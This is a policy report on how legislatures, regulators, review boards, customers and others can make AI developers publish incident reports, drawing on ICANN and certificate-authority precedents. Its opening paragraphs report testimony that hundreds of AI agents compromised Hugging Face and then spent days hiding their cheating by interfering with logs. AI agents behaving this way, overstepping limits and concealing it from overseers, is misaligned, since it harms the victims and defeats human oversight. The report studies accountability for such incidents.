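Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, opened his own investigation in September. He objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its technical report and sent the company 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), which he was free to do without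 a subpoena.

METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, telling senators that around 700 agents had taken part in compromising Hugging Face and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. His testimony strengthens the argument that the incident involved deception, one of the elements California's reporting law requires. But METR had learned this from a review that OpenAI allowed, so the hearing did not compel OpenAI to reveal it.

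No congressional committee is known to have subpoenaed an AI developer over a security incident, though Congress has subpoenaed OpenAI on another subject. In November 2025, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee demanded information about the company's dealings with foreign governments over speech rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

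That may change after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The new committee chairs will also have other priorities. Many of the demands that Hendrix and Jackson list from late November concern Nvidia and its chip exports.

A legislature can also obtain documents from the victim of an incident if the victim is a government body, as Australia's parliament did after the Medicare breach. Parliament did not need OpenAI to hand over anything.

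### Regulators with general powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which CNA notes can include hiding known security weaknesses. It can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that may require written answers as well as existing documents. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

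The FTC issued these demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). They are part of a wider inquiry into AI developers, which Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

The FTC generally has to keep companies' answers confidential while it investigates. The public usually learns what the FTC found only if the agency files a complaint or reaches a settlement. A company that settles accepts a consent order, which often lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost the company more than $50,000. Many of the FTC's data security orders require the company to report future breaches to the agency, and some also require notices to users. In 2021, for example, Flo Health, which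 makes a period-tracking app, agreed to tell users that it had disclosed their health information. The FTC could ask an AI developer to publish post-incident reports as part of a settlement, but if the developer did not agree, the FTC would have to win a case.

The FTC can inform the public more directly through a study. It can order companies to answer questions and then publish its findings, leaving out their trade secrets. In January 2025, it published a staff report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, based partly on answers it required from OpenAI and Anthropic. That study took about a year. A similar study of agent incidents could give the public a useful account, though probably too late to warn anyone about a particular theft.

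Hiding an incident from the FTC can be a crime. In 2016, while the agency was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, hackers copied the personal data of 57 million passengers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who find security flaws. The hackers falsely stated in signed agreements that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the public until new management took over in 2017.

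A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. He had hidden the breach from an agency that was already asking about Uber's security, and his conviction did not depend on a duty to inform the public. The FTC is now asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An executive who deliberately hid a relevant incident from the agency could face a similar charge, but merely declining to publish a report would not be that crime.

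State attorneys general have similar powers under their consumer protection laws. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and its attorney general and those of 14 other states demanded that the company preserve its records, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI responded by promising to publish its findings, but it had already promised a technical report in July.

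California has also subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invites anyone with information about this or similar incidents to contact the state. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, subpoenaed the company too, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The subpoenaed documents go to state lawyers, but the public may see some of their contents if a state sues OpenAI, and a settlement could require OpenAI to publish more.

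### Investigation boards

President Biden created the US Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to publish lessons from major incidents. Its members came from government and industry. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

The board's best-known report, from April 2024, concerned Chinese spies who had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture, as Lawfare recounts. Microsoft had earlier published a likely explanation of how the spies got the key, without firm evidence. It corrected that explanation in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Without those questions, the mistake might have stayed uncorrected for much longer.

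Microsoft was under pressure to cooperate because the government was a victim and a major customer. A developer with less to lose could have refused.

The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in January 2025. They were reviewing Chinese break-ins at nine or more telecommunications companies at the time, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Lawfare notes that the administration kept the order establishing the board but had not appointed new members. In May 2026, The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US* still described the American board as disbanded. No new appointments are known, so the board still formally exists but cannot take a case.

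Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board can compel documents, and an organisation that refuses risks a civil penalty. The government appointed the board's members in May 2026, with Telstra's security chief, Narelle Devine, as chair, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board*. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025* allow outside experts to join individual reviews, which would be useful in a case about AI agents. The board is not known to have reviewed an incident at an AI developer. If it does, the public will get the board's report, but not necessarily the developer's.

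Transport investigators have used similar powers for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings with much of the supporting evidence. People suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies less reason to resist an investigation. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the board reported that the software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The case shows that a public body can investigate and explain a failure involving AI, but the board has no authority over a theft of model weights.

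### Customers, suppliers and investors

A customer can require a developer by contract to report incidents. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* advises businesses that use AI to expect contracts with shorter deadlines for incident notices. If the developer breaks such a term, the customer may be able to end the contract or claim damages. But contracts usually require the customer to keep what it learns confidential, so a customer that wants a public report has to negotiate for one before an incident.

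An AI developer can also be the customer when a supplier has a security incident. In November 2025, an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data, and OpenAI told its users and the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. The public learned about the breach quickly because a customer was free to talk about it and had its own users to warn.

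Few customers have enough bargaining power to make a frontier developer publish reports, though a large government buyer or a cloud provider might. Browser makers already use their control over a market to demand public reports from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. The bylaws of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, let certain outsiders request documents and take disputes to arbitration. AI developers have not accepted comparable arrangements for security incidents.

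OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, going to court if necessary. Since 2025, the law has largely limited inspections to formal records, such as board minutes and material that the directors received. An incident report sent to the board might qualify, but the company can insist that the shareholder keep it confidential.

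Shareholders of a listed company can also propose a vote asking it to publish reports. The result is usually advisory, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control enough votes to defeat such a proposal. Investors may have more influence before a share sale, when the company needs their money.

### Victims, researchers, journalists and employees

A victim can publish its own account without anyone's permission, unless it has agreed to stay silent. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did, which TNW overlooked when it argued in August that every fact Congress was asking about had come from a blog post by the company responsible. The announcement made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent, but Hugging Face could describe only what had happened in its own systems and did not have the records that showed OpenAI's earlier warnings.

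Security researchers can also set a deadline for publication. Many tell a company about a flaw privately and publish the details after an agreed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. The company can prepare its own account before then, knowing that someone will check it. But researchers who join a company's reward programme may have accepted limits on what they can publish.

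Journalists had more success than any American regulator in making unpublished incidents public. Newspapers exposed the 2023 break-in at OpenAI and Google's Gemini incidents. But a newspaper can only embarrass a company that refuses to answer, not order the company to hand over its logs, so OpenAI and Google still decided how much to explain.

Employees may already have the report that others are trying to obtain. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not give them a general right to send documents to the press. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, go further and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

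Employees who raise concerns may still fear for their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, sent the company's board a memo after the 2023 break-in, arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to prevent foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He considered the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason.

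### Whether an outsider needs statutory power

In late 2026, outsiders without statutory power have almost no way to compel AI developers to publish. Hugging Face and the newspapers put pressure on companies to publish, but they could not penalise a company for leaving something out.

Private parties can sometimes force publication when no reporting law applies. A customer can enforce a publication clause under contract law, and browser makers can press a certificate authority to publish by threatening to stop trusting it. These parties need control over something the company cannot easily do without. An individual who sues has no power to demand documents, but can ask a judge to order the company to produce them.

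Statutory power does not guarantee publication either. The FTC and state attorneys general can obtain far more information than a journalist can, but they may publish nothing for years. After an incident, an American outsider's best option is probably to persuade a congressional committee chair to issue a subpoena and publish the results. In Australia, an affected organisation can ask the review board to take the case. A large customer can do more before an incident, by making publication a condition of its next contract.

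| Party | Can it obtain a report? | Can it make the report public? | What happens if the developer refuses? | Has anyone used this against an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suing in an American court | Yes, unless the report is privileged | Usually only if the report becomes part of the court record and the judge does not seal it | Fines or loss of the case | Yes, for training data; not known for an incident report |
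| US congressional committee | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | A contempt vote, then possible prosecution or a lawsuit | Yes, but not known for a security incident |
| Individual members of Congress | Only by asking | Yes, if they receive it | Bad publicity | Yes, in letters to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Partly, through a study, complaint or settlement | A court order | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic |
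| State attorneys general | Yes | Partly, through a lawsuit or settlement | A court order | Yes, OpenAI |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Only if the company cooperates | Yes, in its own report, but it has no known members | No penalty | Not known |
| Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board | Yes, by requiring documents | Yes, in its own report | A civil penalty | Not known |
| US transport investigators | Yes, for transport accidents | Yes, in their own report | A court order | Yes, Uber's self-driving unit |
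| Customers and suppliers | If the contract provides for it | If the contract allows it | Loss of business or a claim for damages | Not known to have compelled publication |
| Investors | Sometimes, through an inspection | Rarely | A lawsuit or loss of investment | Not known for a security incident |
| Victims | By asking or suing | They can publish their own account | Bad publicity or a lawsuit | Yes, Hugging Face published first |
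| Researchers and journalists | Only from their own work or a source | Yes, within legal limits | Bad publicity | Yes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Employees | Some already have access | Legal protection for going public is limited | A complaint to the authorities | Employees have raised concerns, but are not known to have compelled a report |

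## How ICANN's accountability reviews handled incident disclosure

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, gives outsiders several formal ways to challenge its conduct, and since 2015 people have used them to press it to disclose more about security incidents. ICANN has published short notices about its own incidents, often within days, but none of these challenges led it to publish a full post-incident report.

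The precedent is useful because ICANN adopted these procedures without a statute requiring them. It promised openness in its own bylaws and set up ways for others to hold it to that promise, and an AI developer could do the same.

ICANN, a California corporation founded in 1998, oversees the system that converts names such as icann.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. It has contracts with registries, which run domain endings such as .com and .org, and with registrars, which sell domain names to the public. Its power over both comes from those contracts.

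### Four routes to accountability

| Route | Who can use it | What it can lead to | What it produced on incident disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | A team drawn from the groups that take part in ICANN's work | Recommendations, which ICANN's board of directors can reject | Two recommendations in 2021, both rejected |
| Document request | Anyone | Copies of existing documents, unless ICANN has a ground for refusing | Partial answers about a 2015 data exposure |
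| Reconsideration | Anyone materially affected by something ICANN did or failed to do | A new decision by the board | A refusal after 29 months |
| Independent arbitration | Anyone materially harmed by something ICANN did or failed to do | A ruling on whether ICANN broke its own rules | Two cases, neither of which decided whether ICANN had disclosed enough |

Only arbitration lets people outside ICANN make the decision. In reconsideration, a board committee studies the complaint and advises the full board. Since October 2016, an ombudsman has also evaluated these complaints, unless he has a conflict, but he only advises the committee.

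According to ICANN, a claimant now has 120 days after learning of the harm to start arbitration, and no more than 12 months after the action or inaction that caused it. A person harmed by an incident that ICANN kept quiet for over a year might therefore be too late to bring a case.

### The applicant portal exposure

In 2012, ICANN invited organisations to apply to run new domain endings and received 1,930 applications. Applicants used an online portal that held confidential material, including forecasts of their revenue. On 27 February 2015, ICANN received a warning that users of the portal could see one another's data. It confirmed the fault, took the portal offline, along with a related one for registries, and announced the problem on 1 March. Both portals were working again the next day, with new settings.

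Two consulting firms then searched the logs back to the launch of each portal, in April 2013 and March 2014. ICANN's *Response to Documentary Information Disclosure Policy Request* (2015) reports that someone had used the credentials of 17 users to run searches that exposed 330 results. The results, some of which may have included attachments, concerned 96 applicants and 21 registry operators. The searches took place in 36 of nearly 595,000 user sessions.

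A competitor could read a rival's business plan in a single session, so the share of sessions involved (36, or about 0.006% of the total) makes the incident look smaller than it was. A more useful finding is that a small group of credentials accounted for over 60 searches and more than 200 of the exposed records. ICANN said most of the other users had seen the data by accident or belonged to the organisation whose data they saw.

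ICANN gave the affected organisations more information than it gave the public. It told each one which of its data someone had viewed and when. On 27 May it also gave them the users' names and any explanations those users had offered. By that date, 89 days after the warning, ICANN had published the overall figures for the public. This division was reasonable, since the names mattered most to the organisations whose secrets were at risk, and some of the users had probably done nothing wrong.

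### The ten questions

On 5 June 2015, a lawyer for four of the applicants used ICANN's document disclosure policy to send it ten questions about the exposure. ICANN replied 30 days later. It said its public announcements had already dealt with seven of the questions, and it refused to answer the other three.

| Question | ICANN's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly was the security issue? | Logged-in users could sometimes view other users' data |
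| 2. When did it occur? | No start date for the fault, though the consultants checked logs from April 2013 |
| 3. How could it occur? | ICANN had to change the portals' configuration; no account of how the error arose |
| 4. How could ICANN have avoided it? | Refused |
| 5. How did someone discover it? | ICANN received notice on 27 February; no further detail |
| 6. Who raised it? | Listed as answered, but the reply names nobody |
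| 7. How did it come to ICANN's attention? | The same notice |
| 8. What did ICANN do next? | A full account of the shutdown, the investigation and the contact with users |
| 9. How does ICANN enforce the portal's terms against users who break them? | Refused |
| 10. What did ICANN do about one user, whom the lawyer named? | Refused |

The lawyer also asked for the terms this user had accepted and for ICANN's correspondence with him and his lawyers. ICANN supplied the terms but not the correspondence.

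ICANN's first reason for refusing was that the policy covers existing documents, not questions. For questions 4, 9 and 10, it added that the answers could discourage frank internal discussion, that they involved confidential business information or internal procedures, and that legal privilege or a continuing investigation might protect them. It did not say which of these reasons applied to which question. Privilege is a plausible reason for withholding what ICANN told its lawyers about one user, but a much weaker one for declining to explain how to avoid a configuration error. A disclosure rule can prevent grouped objections like these by requiring a separate reason for each item withheld.

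Some of the grounds for withholding the correspondence also don't fit the request well. One covers drafts of letters and other documents, but the lawyer had asked for letters ICANN exchanged with someone else. Another is easier to defend because it covers information whose release would harm the commercial interests of the party that supplied it.

ICANN described its response well but explained very little about its mistake. The three questions it refused to answer concern prevention and consequences. An outsider needs those answers to judge whether ICANN was careless and whether the same thing could happen again.

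The lawyer's request would have been stronger if it had asked for particular documents, such as the reports the consultants had presumably written. ICANN would probably have claimed privilege over those too, but it could not have objected that the lawyer was asking questions rather than requesting documents. Anyone making a request under a similar policy should name the forensic report, the timeline and any list of corrective measures.

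### The arbitrations over .hotel

The four applicants had a commercial reason to ask. Seven organisations wanted to run .hotel, and one of them, HTLD, had applied on behalf of a "community" of hotels. Under ICANN's rules, a community applicant wins without an auction if it scores at least 14 out of 16 in a special evaluation. HTLD passed in June 2014. Several rivals, including the travel company Despegar, began an arbitration against ICANN on 4 March 2015, two days after the portals came back online.

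While that case was under way, the rivals added a complaint about the portal. ICANN's investigation found that Dirk Krischenowski, who had consulted on HTLD's bid, and two associates were responsible for the roughly 60 searches. He acknowledged seeing other applicants' confidential information but denied acting improperly, and said he had not realised the portal was faulty. All three certified that they had not used the information and would delete it.

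The arbitrators ruled for ICANN in February 2016. They declined to consider the portal complaint because the rivals had raised it late and ICANN was still investigating, but left it open for a future case. In August 2016, ICANN's board refused to cancel HTLD's application. The board reasoned that HTLD had submitted its last supporting documents in August 2013, months before the searches, so the information could not have affected the application's score.

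Even if the searches did not help HTLD win the evaluation, a company that has read its competitors' plans could still benefit when it starts selling domain names. The rivals asked the board to reconsider. ICANN put their request on hold during a wider review of community evaluations and rejected it in January 2019.

In December 2019, several of the same companies, led by Fegistry, began a second arbitration. They argued, among other things, that ICANN had mishandled the portal investigation and withheld the information behind its conclusions. In August 2020 an emergency panelist, Christopher Gibson, ordered ICANN not to award .hotel until the case was over. Domain Incite's *ICANN ordered to freeze .hotel after “serious questions” about trade secrets “theft”* quotes his finding that there were "sufficiently serious questions" about whether ICANN had broken its own rules. His concerns included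 "the alleged lack of disclosure".

He was also troubled that ICANN had been inconsistent in describing the people who saw the data and their links to HTLD. The board had found no evidence that anyone passed the data to HTLD, but Domain Incite pointed out that one of the people who had viewed it was HTLD's chief executive at the time.

Gibson's order resembled a temporary injunction. He had decided that the complaint deserved a proper hearing, without finding that ICANN had failed in its duty of transparency. He refused to order ICANN to preserve its records, partly because ICANN had already promised to do so.

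The hearing never led to a ruling on disclosure. *Statement of Decision on the Motion for Summary Adjudication* (Nowaczyk, Matz and Cahill, 2023) dismissed two groups of claims that April. The portal complaint survived because ICANN had not argued that it came too late, and Fegistry's *Amended IRP Request* (2023) still included it in May. In October, the claimants withdrew all their remaining claims. *Looks like the fight for .hotel gTLD is over* (Murphy, 2023) reported that the panel closed the case "with prejudice", which normally prevents claimants from bringing the same claims again. A court in Los Angeles had already dismissed a parallel lawsuit because all applicants had to promise not to sue ICANN.

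More than eight years after the exposure, no arbitrator had decided whether ICANN had told people enough about it. In the second case, ICANN had to hand over some documents, but to the claimants, not to the public. According to Nowaczyk and colleagues, the claimants complained that ICANN had responded to only 12 of their requests and refused 19 others.

An incident report was useful to the claimants mainly as a way to get .hotel, and ICANN accused them of trying to force an auction. They could drop the portal complaint when it no longer suited them, and when they did, the public lost its chance of a ruling. An AI developer that offered arbitration only to affected companies would create the same problem, unless someone seeking publication could also bring a case.

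### The 2018 guidelines

ICANN published its Cybersecurity Transparency Guidelines in August 2018. Manderson, the staff member who announced them, wrote that ICANN had noticed a gap late in the previous year between its internal procedures and what its community expected. Under the guidelines, ICANN discloses major vulnerabilities and the incidents that result from them if they:

- cause significant risk to the security of ICANN's systems
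- cause significant risk to the rights and interests of the people whose data it holds
- require disclosure by law

The disclosures go into a public log, which is supposed to cover each incident, ICANN's response and the impact. The initial goal was to publish within 60 days of becoming aware of an incident, and eventually within 30.

ICANN's 60-day deadline is slow compared with the 72 hours that many laws allow for a confidential report to an authority, but it applies to publication. The threshold is also sensible, because a serious risk is enough to require disclosure. Under the same threshold, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have to publish something even if the thief had not yet used them.

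Enforcement is weak because the deadline is only a goal, ICANN decides which incidents are major, and the guidelines set no penalty for leaving one out.

### What the incident log contains

In June 2026, ICANN's log had 19 entries, the first from 28 August 2018 and the latest from 29 October 2025. Nine of them give enough dates to estimate the delay before publication.

| Entry published | Incident | Counting from | Delay |
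|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2018 | Flaw in a database of registrars' contact details | System taken offline, 2 October | 10 days |
| 30 January 2019 | Network fault | Fault, 28 January | 2 days |
| 12 April 2019 | Cryptocurrency-mining software on the community wiki | Wiki taken offline, 11 April | 1 day |
| 27 March 2020 | Strangers disrupting a public video meeting | Meeting, 27 March | Same day |
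| 3 June 2022 | Flaw in the wiki's software | Awareness, 2 June | 1 day |
| 6 September 2024 | Flood of traffic that disrupted ICANN's website | Attack, 3 September | 3 days |
| 12 February 2025 | Takeover of ICANN's account on X through phishing | Awareness, 11 February | 1 day |
| 16 September 2025 | Two people's contact details sent to a former supplier's addresses | Error, 14 August | 33 days |
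| 29 October 2025 | Test system that let users identify one another | Alert, 7 October | 22 days |

The median delay is two days, and all nine are well within the 60-day goal. Only one exceeds 30 days, counting from the error, so ICANN may still have met the 30-day target if it noticed the mistake a few days later.

These delays run until ICANN first published something, even if that account was incomplete. The entry on the X account is dated 12 February but describes repairs that continued until 6 March. The other ten entries, more than half of the total, have no usable starting date, so an outsider cannot check whether ICANN met its goal for them. A log like this should always give the date each incident was discovered.

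Most of the incidents were minor. Seven entries concern flaws that nobody is known to have exploited maliciously, and five concern service interruptions. Four concern information that was visible to people who should not have seen it. The remaining three concern hostile acts by outsiders, who disrupted the video meeting, took over the X account and installed the mining software. The entry on the meeting is one of the longest in the log, although the two strangers who disrupted it with an offensive image posed little risk to ICANN's systems.

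One of the more serious entries is from June 2020. For four days, ICANN had accidentally revealed the addresses of hidden servers that registries use to send it their lists of domain names. According to the entry, ICANN made the mistake while fixing a different fault.

The April 2019 entry about the wiki comes closest to a proper post-incident report. In it, ICANN explained that the wiki had slowed, that someone was probably exploiting a flaw in its software to mine cryptocurrency, and that ICANN had restored an earlier copy and repaired the flaw. ICANN also acknowledged that the software's maker had identified the flaw on 20 March, 22 days before ICANN took the wiki offline, and said it had since joined the maker's alert list. A day later, it added that its investigation had found no further effects. The entry shows that an organization can explain an incident's cause and correction in a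 few hundred words, without waiting months.

The October 2025 entry is less informative. As in 2015, a fault let organisations using an ICANN system see information about one another, though this time they saw little more than each other's identities. The fault affected 14 of the 26 organisations on the system, which was used for testing. ICANN reported that it had found the root cause but did not say what it was, so ten years after the lawyer's third question, the public still had no explanation from ICANN of how such a fault could occur.

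Entries have also become rarer. ICANN published 12 in the log's first 25 months and seven in the following five years, with none between June 2022 and September 2024. ICANN may have had fewer incidents, or it may have stopped logging small ones. Readers can't tell which from the log, because ICANN alone chooses what goes in it.

The log covers ICANN's own systems and those of its suppliers. It does not include breaches at registries and registrars, which hold far more information about the public.

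### What registrars must already tell ICANN

Section 3.20 of the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement, ICANN's standard contract with registrars, requires a registrar to notify ICANN within seven days of any unauthorised access to customers' account information or domain registration data. The notice must describe the type of access, how it happened, how many customers it affected and what the registrar did in response. ICANN can suspend or end the accreditation of a registrar that breaks the contract, and a registrar without accreditation cannot itself register names under endings such as .com.

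The clause in effect requires a report to a regulator, with ICANN in the regulator's place. It requires more than the American state laws on frontier AI. But it does not require publication, and it applies only when customer or registration data is involved, so the theft of a registrar's software alone would not trigger it. A similar clause in a contract with an AI developer would need to mention model weights explicitly.

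### The recommendations on disclosure

Earlier reviews had touched on disclosure but created no duty to publish incident reports. In 2012, the first review of ICANN's security, stability and resiliency recommended that ICANN help others share information about threats responsibly. In 2013, the second accountability and transparency review recommended a single published policy on redactions and regular checks on whether old redactions were still necessary. These measures would have helped readers of any redacted incident report.

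The second security review went further. Its final report, from January 2021, made 63 recommendations, two of them on disclosure:

- Recommendation 6.1 asked ICANN to promote good practice in disclosing vulnerabilities among registries and registrars, and to write it into their contracts if voluntary measures failed.
- Recommendation 6.2 asked ICANN to pass information about security problems promptly to "trusted and relevant parties", including news of breaches at registries and registrars. ICANN would also report on vulnerabilities at least once a year, using anonymised figures.

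Neither would have required a public report on any particular breach. The first part of 6.2 covers notification, and the annual figures resemble the anonymised summaries that American states will produce under their AI laws.

In its first response, in July 2021, the board approved 13 of the 63 recommendations, rejected 16 and left 34 pending, according to ICANN's *Scorecard* (2021). It put 6.1 and 6.2 among the pending recommendations it would probably reject. It said 6.2's focus on disclosure "appears difficult or nearly impossible to implement", a phrase that ICANN's *SSR2 Pending* (2022) repeats in its questions to the review team. The board noted that parts of the recommendation were unclear but didn't otherwise explain why disclosure would be so difficult.

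### The industry's objections and the review team's replies

ICANN (2022) quotes the objections in a staff assessment. The registries' group supported disclosure policies as good business practice but did not want ICANN to become a "clearinghouse, gatekeeper, or regulator" for them. The registrars' group argued that ICANN should not dictate how companies operate, especially without their agreement. Namecheap, a large registrar, opposed any recommendation that would change the registrars' contract.

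A group representing trademark owners supported the recommendations but worried about companies that run a domain ending for their own brand. It wanted to limit disclosure to systems directly involved in running the domain, so that a carmaker with its own ending, for example, would not have to tell ICANN about every weakness in its business. A rule for AI developers could similarly cover only the systems that hold model weights and the credentials that open them.

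ICANN's staff sent the review team written questions in February 2022 and received answers a month later. On recommendation 6.1, the team noted that some national registries were already certified under international security standards, and suggested a public web page showing which registries had passed audits. It accepted that some companies would resist new terms and proposed adding them as contracts came up for renewal.

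Its answers on 6.2 were weaker. When staff asked what the existing disclosure process lacked, the team said it had heard of people who tried to report a problem and were "redirected and redirected until they just gave up". It would count the recommendation a success if people found reporting easier. That is a worthwhile aim, but it concerns outsiders reporting flaws to ICANN rather than ICANN disclosing breaches. Staff also asked which security issues besides breaches the reports should include. The team referred them to a footnote listing certified national registries, which does not answer the question.

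The review team did not specify what counted as a breach, who the trusted parties were or how quickly they should be told of one. ICANN staff called the team's evidence anecdotal and advised the board to reject both recommendations.

### The board's reasons for rejecting both

The board did so on 16 November 2022, almost 22 months after the final report. ICANN's *Scorecard SSR2 Pending Recommendations* (2022) gives the board's reasons. The board considered the transparency guidelines, disclosure process and incident log sufficient for ICANN's own systems. It replied that new duties for registries and registrars would require changes to their contracts. The board could not impose these changes alone, because they have to come from ICANN's policy-making process or from voluntary negotiation.

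The point about contracts is correct in that ICANN could not order a registry to disclose its breaches to others just because a review team thought it should. But Recommendation 6.2 was addressed to ICANN, which could have carried out some of it without new contracts. Registrars already had to tell ICANN about breaches of customer data. ICANN could have published an anonymous annual count of those notices, or considered which of them it could share with other registrars at risk. The board addressed neither possibility in its reasons.

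The incident log also lacks the annual figures requested in Recommendation 6.2. It lists selected incidents but does not show how many vulnerabilities were reported to ICANN or how long repairs took.

The registries and registrars that would have had to disclose more could refuse new contract terms, while the people whose data they held took no part in the negotiations. The same review had recommended adding independent security experts to ICANN's negotiating team to represent everyone outside those companies. The board rejected that in 2021 because the contracts do not provide for a third party in the talks. It added that ICANN itself negotiates with the public interest in mind.

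### What the power to recommend achieved

The second security review created no new duty to disclose incidents, but ICANN did have to explain its response to the recommendations. Its bylaws give the board six months to respond to a review's final report and require reasons for any recommendation it rejects. As a result, anyone can read the industry's objections, the review team's replies and the board's decision, and see where the board left part of a recommendation unanswered. Few AI developers would publish this much about recommendations they rejected.

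The largest improvement in disclosure, the 2018 guidelines, came before the review's final report, and ICANN presented them as its own initiative. The earlier reviews and the complaints about the portal may have influenced ICANN, but there is no clear evidence that they did. If ICANN shortened its deadline or stopped keeping the log, a later review could only recommend that it reconsider.

The reviewers were not fully independent of ICANN's board. In October 2017, the board paused most of the second security review for several months because of concerns about the team's scope and resources. In 2020, the third accountability and transparency review team recommended suspending further security reviews until a later team could decide whether they should continue.

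An AI developer could copy this arrangement by letting outside experts review its incident disclosures and promising to answer every recommendation in writing. That would be better than leaving disclosure to its executives, particularly if the recommendations specified which incidents require a report, who receives it and when it is due. But the developer could still reject a recommendation, as ICANN's board did. Browser makers have more power over certificate authorities, because they can stop trusting one that refuses to report.

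## How browser makers make certificate authorities publish reports

Browser makers require certificate authorities to publish reports about their own failures, with the first usually due within three days. The requirement is in the browser makers' rules, not in a statute, and they can enforce it by taking away most of a certificate authority's business.

### Why a certificate authority needs browsers

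When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site proves its identity with a certificate, a small file signed by a certificate authority. The visitor's device makes a secure connection only if it already trusts that authority, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

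The authority signs certificates with a secret number, its signing key. Anyone who steals the key, or takes over the computers that use it, can make a certificate for any website. The attacker still has to get between the victim and the real site, for instance by controlling part of the victim's internet connection. The browser will then treat the attacker's fake site as genuine.

Browser makers keep lists of the certificate authorities they trust, known as root stores. If a browser maker removes an authority from its list, visitors to that authority's customers' websites see a full-page warning, so the customers soon buy their certificates elsewhere.

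### DigiNotar's silence

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that supplied certificates to ordinary websites and many of the Dutch government's online services. According to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report on DigiNotar's collapse (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found out on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. It cancelled the false certificates it knew about, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it did not tell the browser makers.

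DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for Google's websites. In August, someone used it to intercept or redirect the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user asked on a Google support forum about a warning from his Chrome browser, which ran extra checks on certificates for Google's websites. His question made the false certificate public 40 days after DigiNotar had discovered the break-in.

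Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar from its list within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists "failure to notify" as the first reason, because DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the false certificates even though some were for Mozilla's own website. The other reasons were that nobody knew how many false certificates existed and that attackers were already using them. Another authority, Comodo, had suffered a similar attack earlier that year, but it contained the damage, told Mozilla immediately and stayed on the list. Other authorities could conclude from the two cases that reporting a break-in was safer than hiding it.

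At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first did not block DigiNotar's certificates for public services. The government withdrew its assurances after an audit, and Mozilla then blocked those certificates too. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, nine weeks after the company discovered the intrusion.

Fox-IT began work on 30 August, and the Dutch state published its interim report six days later. The 101-page final report followed in August 2012. In it, Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but warned that the list was incomplete, because the intruder had taken over all eight signing servers and tampered with their logs. Fox-IT left out details about the intruder's identity and gave them only to the authorities. The Dutch telecoms regulator had commissioned a report from another firm and refused to publish it. That report came out in October 2012, after a journalist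 went to court.

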